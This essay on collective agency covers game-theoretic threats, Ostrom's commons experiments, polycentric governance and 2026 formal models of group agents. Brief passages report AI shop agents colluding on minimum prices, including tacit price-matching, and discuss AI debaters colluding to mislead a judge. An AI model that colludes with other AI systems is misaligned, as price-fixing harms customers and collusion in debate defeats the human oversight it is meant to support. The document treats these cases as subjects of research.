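Hobbes's claim about promises is harder to answer than his claim about judgement. Suppose Ana and Ben play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. If they play only once, a promise to cooperate doesn't change these payoffs, so each still earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

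If they play repeatedly, each can threaten to punish the other in later rounds. Suppose both use the grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a dollar in the next round. δ can also be the probability that there will be a next round.

- If Ana keeps cooperating, she gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).
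- If she defects now, she gets 5 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, if δ is at least 0.5. At 0.8, cooperation is worth $15 to her and defection $9. At 0.4, cooperation is worth $5 and defection about $5.67, so the threat doesn't deter her. No outsider has to carry out the threat, because once Ana and Ben each expect the other to defect, defecting is the best either can do.

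The punishment doesn't have to last forever. If they defect for two rounds and then go back to cooperating, Ana gains $2 by cheating and loses $2 in each of the next two rounds. The threat then works if δ + δ² is at least 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62. A single round of punishment works only if the next round matters as much as this one.

These threats conflict with the middle standard of coherence. While Ana and Ben punish each other, each passes up $2 a round, although both would rather cooperate again. If they meet after a defection, both gain by agreeing to forgive it. But if each knows beforehand that they will, the threat no longer deters anyone. A pair that always took its sure gains, even after someone had cheated, could not use such threats. They would need punishments that at least one of them wanted to carry out, such as a fine that the cheat pays to the victim.

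Threats also don't determine which agreement the pair will keep. They could both defect in every round, since neither would gain by cooperating alone. If δ is 0.9, threats can even support a deal in which Ben always cooperates while Ana defects every other round. Ana then averages $4 a round and Ben $1.50, but he would get only $1 a round if he refused. In theory, threats fail if both know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both will defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

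Anthropic's tests show that repeated play can have very different outcomes. Between three and eight AI agents ran competing shops with identical costs, each trying to maximize profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The shops coordinated without a central authority, though their customers might have been better off with one. But in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could talk all settled on the same strategy, then all defected at the same time and lost much of their reward.

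### Members who hold the sword

People cooperate in some settings where the theory of threats gives them no reason to. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports a laboratory test of Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words. Groups in the experiments shared a common-pool resource. Such resources, like fisheries and pastures, are hard to keep people out of, and each user leaves less for the others.

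In these experiments, each of eight people had tokens to invest in every round. They could invest each token for a fixed 5 cents or put it into the shared resource, where the return depended on how much the whole group had put in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the resource, but the theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 8 each, or 64 in total.

Both totals fit a resource that pays 23 − X/4 cents per token, where X is the group's total. If all eight people put in 5 tokens each, the resource pays 13 cents per token, 8 cents more than the alternative. Someone who adds a sixth token earns an extra 6.5 cents but costs the other seven people 8.75 cents in total. At 8 tokens each, nobody gains by adding or removing one, and the group earns 40% of the maximum it could earn from the resource.

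*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports the results of the research programme, with average returns given as a share of the maximum.

| Condition | Tokens each | Return | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 10 | 37% | |
| No talking, no fines | 25 | −3% | |
| Discussion before every round | 10 | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| Discussion before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
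| Fines without discussion | 25 | 39% before costs | |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after costs | |
| Group agreed on its own plan and fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Group could do this but didn't | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Talk alone had a large effect, although nobody had to keep a promise. After each round, people learned the group's total but not who had put in what, so they could only scold an unknown culprit. One participant complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Such scolding often got the culprit to keep the agreement again. It worked less well with 25 tokens, when people had more to gain by cheating.

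Fines did little good without an agreement. In the conditions with fines, people could see what each of the others had put in, and could pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine someone between 10 and 80 cents. They used fines much more than the theory predicted, sometimes in revenge against people they suspected of having fined them. The fees and fines cancelled out all the group's gains from better behaviour.

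The groups that chose their own punishments did best. Four of six groups of experienced players agreed on a plan and a scale of fines, hardly needed the fines, and kept about 90% of the maximum return after paying them. Under standard theory, this shouldn't happen, because working out a system of fines takes effort and benefits everyone, so each person should leave it to the others. Hobbes's founding agreement has the same problem, since people have to make it before there is a sovereign to enforce it.

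The comparison with the other two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups themselves decided whether to adopt fines, and those that managed to agree may have been more cooperative anyway. A follower of Hobbes could also say that the laboratory was the sovereign, since the experimenters collected the fines and nobody could refuse to pay or take someone else's tokens by force. But the members decided whom to fine, and an authority that only carries out their decisions is much weaker than the one Hobbes described and, like Heng's counter, needs no goals of its own.

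An outside authority can also make things worse if it enforces its rules weakly. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) describes an experiment in ten Colombian villages whose people depended on local forests. After some rounds of a similar game, people in five villages could talk to each other. In the other five, a new rule limited everyone to the level of use that was best for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection in each round. The villagers under the rule took more from the forest than those who could only talk.

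### Many centres of authority

Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics for this work, compared the laboratory results with hundreds of real cases. Many governments took over forests and fisheries from local people but lacked the money and staff to watch them. The local people, who had limited their use under their own rules, then had no reason to hold back. In Nepal, farmers who ran their own irrigation systems grew more and shared the water more evenly than farmers on government systems, even though their systems were made of mud, rock and sticks and the government often built with concrete.

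Ostrom looked for rules shared by all the successful groups and found none. The cases contained 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what they could take. The groups that lasted did share some more general features. It was clear who belonged, most members had a say in the rules, and the people who watched for cheating were members or answered to them. Punishments started low and rose for repeat offenders. Ostrom never found a group that used the grim trigger. Two-thirds of roughly a hundred later studies confirmed that long-lasting groups mostly fit this description and failed ones don't.

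In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the word "polycentric" for an arrangement with many formally independent centres of decision. These centres form a system, they argued, to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts with each other, or turn to a central body to settle their disputes. A group can be coherent in this sense without a common goal or a single ruler. Policing in American cities is an example. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, the most efficient arrangement had many separate departments for work such as patrols, and a few large providers of radio and crime laboratories.

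Polycentric arrangements can miss gains that a single agent would take. Suppose an extra day of water would grow two more sacks of rice in one valley but only one in the next. Even if each valley shares out its own water perfectly, both would be better off if the second sold a day's water to the first. A contract between the valleys would recover the gain, but it would also bring them closer to acting as one agent, as John and David's pizza contract did.

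Ostrom also warns against leaving everything to local groups. Lobsters live along the coast from Newfoundland to the Carolinas, and swordfish migrate from the Caribbean to Newfoundland, so others may catch what one village spares. Local groups can also fight one another, and they may lack the science to understand what they manage. Many have failed, especially where the users were strangers who couldn't talk to each other. Ostrom proposes adding larger bodies that overlap with the local ones, for jobs such as research, settling disputes and managing resources that cross boundaries.

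Hobbes would ask who has the last word when two of these bodies disagree, and would call whoever has it the sovereign. But different bodies can have the last word on different questions, just as Ana can decide about the garden and Ben about the kitchen. The difficult cases are disagreements about whose question it is, for example when Ben wants to grow herbs on the kitchen windowsill. A court could decide such cases without deciding anything else. It would need enough power to enforce its rulings, and the members would need a way to stop it from using that power to decide other questions too.

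## Formal tests of when a group is an agent

As a working test, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps people predict what it does. The test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished predicting a thing from its physics, from its design, and from the beliefs and desires one attributes to it. An ant colony passes, because people can predict much of what it does by supposing that it wants to survive, grow and protect its queen. It has no ruler or assembly to represent it, which Hobbes thought a multitude needed to become one person. A crowd in a shopping mall fails, because asking what the crowd wants doesn't help anyone predict where it will go.

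Agents of this kind often contain one another, as a company contains departments and a department contains employees. Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of such nested agents and sets three requirements:

- Wholes and parts must be the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
- The theory must be able to describe real situations, such as conflicts between levels, or a whole that gains power at its parts' expense.
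- The objects must have something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels. A company may want its employees to be more loyal, for example.

Ngo prefers the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical". In a comment on Kulveit's essay, he pointed out that a theory of three layers with different functions would be hierarchical and still fail the first requirement. Harsanyi's weighted sum meets that requirement, since a sum of utility functions is a utility function, but it can't describe a whole whose interests differ from its members'. Two papers from 2026 offer more general theories, based on quite different ideas of what an agent is.

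### Predicting a group as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) make Dennett's test exact in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They call a group an agent if a simpler causal model, which replaces the members with one rational agent, correctly predicts what the group does, even after someone intervenes to change its circumstances.

Their definition of an agent builds on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which identifies agents as things that change their behaviour when its consequences change. In one of its examples, a mouse looks for cheese and may slip on the way. If someone moves the cheese and the mouse can learn of it, the mouse takes a different route. It also adapts when slipping becomes more likely, but only as long as its position affects whether it finds the cheese. So the mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake, and about its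 position only as a means of getting it.

Jørgensen and colleagues separate each variable, such as the way the mouse turns, from the mechanism that sets it, such as the mouse's policy for turning. A mechanism is an agent with a given utility function if its policy maximises expected utility whatever the other mechanisms are. To test a group, they compare a detailed model that contains every member with a simple model that has one decision-maker. A translation turns the members' actions into the group's action, and interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if two routes always give the same prediction:

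1. Intervene in the detailed model, let the members react, and translate the result.
2. Translate the intervention, make it in the simple model, and let the single agent react.

The abstraction is strong if every intervention in the simple model corresponds to at least one in the detailed model.

Anything counts as an agent given a suitable utility function. If every outcome has the same utility, every policy maximises it, so even a falling stone behaves optimally. Only a utility function that gives all three homes the same value fits the swaps Ana and Ben refuse under their veto rule. It also fits their move from town to the hills, because a tie permits any choice. The couple would then count as an agent, but the model could not predict any of their choices.

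Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the stone, but a group that changed its behaviour aimlessly whenever its circumstances changed would still fit a constant utility function and wrongly count as non-trivial.

A reviewer of Kulveit's essay sketched a stricter condition, under which a choice shows intent only if some beliefs and some utility function make it the single best option. Suppose Ana and Ben can each call heads, call tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Ana's choice can show intent, because she may want to match Ben and believe that he will call the opposite if she calls heads or tails. The pair's joint choice can't show intent, because two tosses give an even mixture of the four combinations of heads and tails, and the mixture's expected utility can't be higher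 than that of the best combination. If Ana and Ben each call heads or tails instead of tossing, the pair can have a collective intent.

### A goal that neither part has

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns from rewards by trial and error. One common design has two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The actor's objective is a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's objective is accuracy, so neither part has reward itself as its objective.

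Suppose one action leads to a good state 20% of the time and another does so 70% of the time. The good state brings a reward 90% of the time, and the bad state 10% of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the first action and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for the second, so the actor picks the second. Swapping the two states' reward probabilities changes the predictions to 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the first action. A single agent that maximised expected reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for all such probabilities, so the model with one agent is a strong abstraction of the model with two.

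Kenton and colleagues had suggested this view of the pair without arguing for it. The choice of model affects what a safety researcher would conclude. A standard method for finding incentives implies that neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to influence the state, although the system as a whole steers towards the rewarding state. Like List and Pettit's group agents, the pair has an aim that neither member has.

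The result shows that the pair is one agent only under the interventions that the translation covers, which change the pair's environment but not its internal parts, such as the critic. If someone made the critic predict a reward of 1 for a useless action, the actor would choose that action, which a reward-maximising agent would not do. The proof also assumes that the critic predicts perfectly, while a real critic is still learning.

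Although the actor and critic pass the test with different objectives, two players with identical payoffs can fail it. In Hi-Lo, Ana and Ben may settle on low, the worse match, if each responds as well as possible to the other, while one agent choosing for both would always pick high. Jørgensen and colleagues use this game to show that whether the pair counts as one agent depends on how the members reason. Both would choose high, and the pair would count as one agent, if each assumed that the other would adapt to their choice or if they used team reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' method gives a different result because it assigns all decisions that respond to the same utility variable to one agent. If a single variable recorded the payoff that Ana and Ben share, they would count as one agent under this method even when they were stuck on low.

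### Parts that never adapt

Someone who runs many AI systems together might want a guarantee that they won't form an agent with goals of its own. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind, their Proposition 16. Suppose the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and two further conditions hold. None of the members that make up the group ever changes its policy in response to the other mechanisms, and the translation never merges different observations into one. The group is then not a non-trivial agent, whatever utility function one tries. The proof has four steps:

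1. Take any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, some intervention in the detailed model produces each of them.
2. The members keep the same policies in both cases, so their actions depend on their observations in the same way.
3. Because the translation keeps different observations apart, the group's action also depends on its observations in the same way.
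4. The simple model has to match the detailed one, so its single decision-maker has the same policy in both settings. It never adapts, so it isn't a non-trivial agent.

The condition about observations excludes cases where an agent only seems to change its policy. Suppose Ben always takes an umbrella when the clouds are dark and never when they are pale, but the simple model records only whether the sky is cloudy. If the climate changes and more of the clouds are dark, Ben takes an umbrella on more of the cloudy days, so in the simple model he seems to have changed his policy even though he still follows the same rule.

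The proposition is little reassurance about capable agents, because they adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues mention AI debate as a possible application, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method may fail if the debaters collude. But debaters who adjust their strategies to each other don't meet the proposition's fixed-policy condition, so ruling out collusion between them would require a stronger theorem.

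### Five countries that vote on pollution

Few groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close some simulated groups came. They created five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d vary by citizen. The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility function has the same form.

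The interventions lowered citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples to translate these changes into changes in the five countries' utility functions. The researchers then predicted each country's pollution in 500 new cases and compared the errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the level without intervention.

| Voting rule | Model's error | Baseline error | Improvement |
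|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The errors are average distances from the true pollution level, added up over the five countries.

Under VCG, citizens report their utility functions, payments make truthful reporting optimal, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each individual function, so the country is exactly one agent, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the neural network. No similar argument applies to the median vote, so its 88.6% is the more informative result.

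But pollution is an easy question to vote on, because each citizen has one favourite level, given what other countries do, and likes other levels less the further they are from it. With preferences like these, majority votes can't form a cycle. The simulation therefore doesn't show how the test would treat Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose votes on where to live do form a cycle.

The result for random dictators is also hard to interpret. Once a country has drawn its dictator, it behaves exactly like one agent, the citizen who was drawn. The model did badly because it had to predict a single number before the dictator was known. The definition of abstraction compares whole probability distributions, so a model that also drew each country's utility function at random might do much better. As it stands, the score measures how predictable a group is, and a group can be unpredictable even when one person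 is in charge.

### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) defines an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. This follows active inference, which treats goals as predictions that an agent acts to make true. For example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to petting one. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability, so an outcome that is certain has a utility of 0, and less likely outcomes have lower utility.

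Suppose the members have distributions P₁ to Pₙ and weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to 1. There are two standard ways to combine them:

- Linear pooling averages the probabilities: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o).
- Logarithmic pooling multiplies them: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z. Dividing by Z, the total of these products over all outcomes, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Linear pooling amounts to drawing a member at random and following that member's distribution. The formula for logarithmic pooling comes from taking Harsanyi's weighted sum of the members' utilities, raising e to the power of each total and rescaling the results. Logarithmic pooling also lets any member with a positive weight veto an outcome by assigning it zero probability, because the pooled probability is a product and is zero if any factor is zero.

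A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own:

Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing a holiday together, and their preferences have equal weight. Both put the lake first. Ana's second choice is the sea, Ben's is the mountains, and each almost rules out the other's second choice.

| | Lake | Sea | Mountains | Expected log score |
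|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 0.5999 | 0.4 | 0.0001 | −0.674 for Ana |
| Ben alone | 0.5999 | 0.0001 | 0.4 | −0.674 for Ben |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9794 | 0.0103 | 0.0103 | −0.605 for each |
| Linear pool | 0.5999 | 0.20005 | 0.20005 | −2.332 for each |

In the logarithmic pool, the lake's probability is still 0.5999 before rescaling, while the sea and the mountains are each at √(0.4 × 0.0001), or about 0.006. A group that follows this pool therefore goes to the lake almost every time, and both members gain.

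Small changes in the probabilities can eliminate the gain. If Ana and Ben give the lake 0.599 and their least favourite place 0.001, pooling lowers each one's score from −0.680 to −0.725. Pooling works better when each dislikes the other's second choice more. If they give their least favourite place 0.0001 instead, that place scores −9.2 rather than −6.9, but its probability in the pool falls from 3.1% to 1.0%, which more than offsets the lower score.

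With only two outcomes, Lee and colleagues prove that two members with different distributions can't benefit from logarithmic pooling unless one of them loses. If member i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, member i's gain is

(x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

The logarithm is positive if xᵢ is above one half and negative if it is below, so each member gains only if the pool's probability is more extreme than their own. But x always lies between the two members' probabilities. If Ana's probability is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.6, an equal pool gives about 0.79, so Ben gains and Ana loses. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the pool gives 0.5 and both lose.

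Linear pooling fails with any number of outcomes. The proof uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The weighted average of the members' gains equals the members' average entropy, minus the pool's entropy, minus a further amount that is never negative. Averaging different distributions always produces one with more entropy than the members have on average, so the average gain is negative and at least one member must lose.

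With three or more outcomes and logarithmic pooling, every member of a group of any size can gain, for any weights that don't give everything to one member. The proof uses members like Ana and Ben, who each give most of their probability to a shared outcome, a small probability to a favourite of their own, and a far smaller one to every other member's favourite. Some sets of members are incompatible, meaning that no positive weights let them all gain.

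The theory meets Kulveit's first requirement, since a pool of distributions is another distribution. One can also replace a member with several smaller members whose own pool equals that member, without changing the whole. This was not possible with the rankings in Mori's districts, but it works here because log probabilities give everyone a common scale. However, Lee and colleagues prove that a member can gain from joining while one of its own parts loses. For example, a person might benefit from joining a productive team while the part of them that wants to sleep is worse off.

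This theory, though, makes it too easy to divide a mind into parts, because any distribution without zeros is the logarithmic pool of as many different members as one likes. Being able to describe a mind as a coalition is therefore no evidence that it contains one. This matters for Lee and colleagues' application of the theory to language models. They show that if a developer gives more weight to a helpful persona while keeping the model's behaviour nearly unchanged, some opposing persona must also gain weight, unless personas similar to the helpful one lose weight. They add that these personas are components of a mathematical model and need not correspond to anything identifiable in the network.

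### Whether log probability measures welfare

Ana gains from the holiday merger because pooling makes her more decisive, which she could have managed without Ben. By her own utilities the lake is best, and alone she goes to the sea four times in ten only because under the theory she chooses at random from her own distribution. Going to the lake for certain would score log 0.5999, or −0.511, which is better than the −0.605 she gets from the pool. An agent that already chose its favourite every time could never gain by merging.

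The measure also makes an easy-going partner harmful, though in ordinary life someone who doesn't mind where you go is the easiest person to travel with. If Ben had no preference and gave each place a probability of one third, pooling his distribution equally with Ana's would flatten hers and lower her score from −0.674 to −0.753. Lee and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by joining such a partner.

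The impossibility for two outcomes also depends on this measure. Lee and colleagues begin with a more general definition, in which a member's welfare needn't match its distribution. Suppose that, left alone, Ana would almost always end up in town although she prefers the coast, and Ben almost always on the coast although he prefers town. Pooling their distributions with equal weight gives each home a 50% chance, so both are better off.

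They adopt log probability because neural networks such as language models learn by maximising it. But training adjusts a network's probabilities to fit existing text, whereas in the theory of pooling a member's probabilities stay fixed and the member does well when the outcomes fit them. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, draw the same distinction between beliefs, which should change to fit the world, and desires, which are satisfied when the world changes to fit them. They argue that a single prediction can't do both jobs. If Ana reaches for a mug by predicting that her hand is already there, she can't use the same prediction to track where her hand is, yet people do monitor their movements while making them. People with addictions can also feel driven to take a drug that they don't expect to enjoy. *Active inference and speech motor control*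 likewise objects that people can believe one outcome is the most likely and desire another.

Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, calls the distinction unnecessary and explains desire as a kind of inference that starts with the agent's emotional state and ends with how much confidence it places in particular courses of action. Even on that view, only some of an agent's predictions may be desires. If Ana's 90% forecast of rain and Ben's 10% forecast are pooled to 50%, each one's expected score falls from −0.325 to −1.204 by Lee and colleagues' measure. But we can't tell from their forecasts whether Ana or Ben wants rain, so we can't tell from these scores whether either of them is worse off.

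### Passing one test and failing the other

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as one agent if a single utility function predicts how it will react, whether or not its members like the result. In Lee and colleagues' theory, every logarithmic pool has a single utility function by construction, and the remaining question is whether each member gains from it.

A household in which Ana decides everything therefore passes the causal test, as long as she adapts sensibly to her circumstances. It fails the welfare test, because Ben does badly. In the holiday example, giving Ana all the weight would lower Ben's expected score from −0.674 to −3.991.

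Whether a group can pass the welfare test and fail the causal one depends on what counts as rational. The holiday pool benefits both members, but it selects the mountains about one time in a hundred. An agent that always maximises expected utility would do that only if it liked the mountains as much as the lake, so the only utility function that fits the pool gives all three places the same value and predicts nothing. But Jørgensen and colleagues allow other definitions of rationality. Suppose a rational agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. An agent with the weighted average of Ana's and Ben's utilities would then reproduce the pool exactly, even after someone changed their tastes. By that standard every logarithmic pool passes the causal test, including the one with 0.599 and 0.001, in which both members lose.

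Lee and colleagues also assume that the group acts on the pooled distribution. Their theory covers whether members would welcome a joint agent, but not whether they would manage to act as one. In Hi-Lo, Ana and Ben have the same utilities, so neither loses anything by pooling, but they can still both choose low if each chooses separately.

A group might also be more than a collection of individuals even if it has no goals. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for synergy, which is information that several sources carry together but not separately. If Ana and Ben each toss a coin, for example, neither coin alone shows whether the two match. In Riedl's experiments, AI agents played a guessing game without communicating directly and with only minimal feedback on how the group was doing. Giving each agent a persona created stable differences between them,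 and Riedl found that the right prompts could turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. In the groups that performed well, the agents shared objectives and made complementary contributions. But the measure of synergy involves no utility function, so a market of specialised traders could score highly on it without having preferences of its own.
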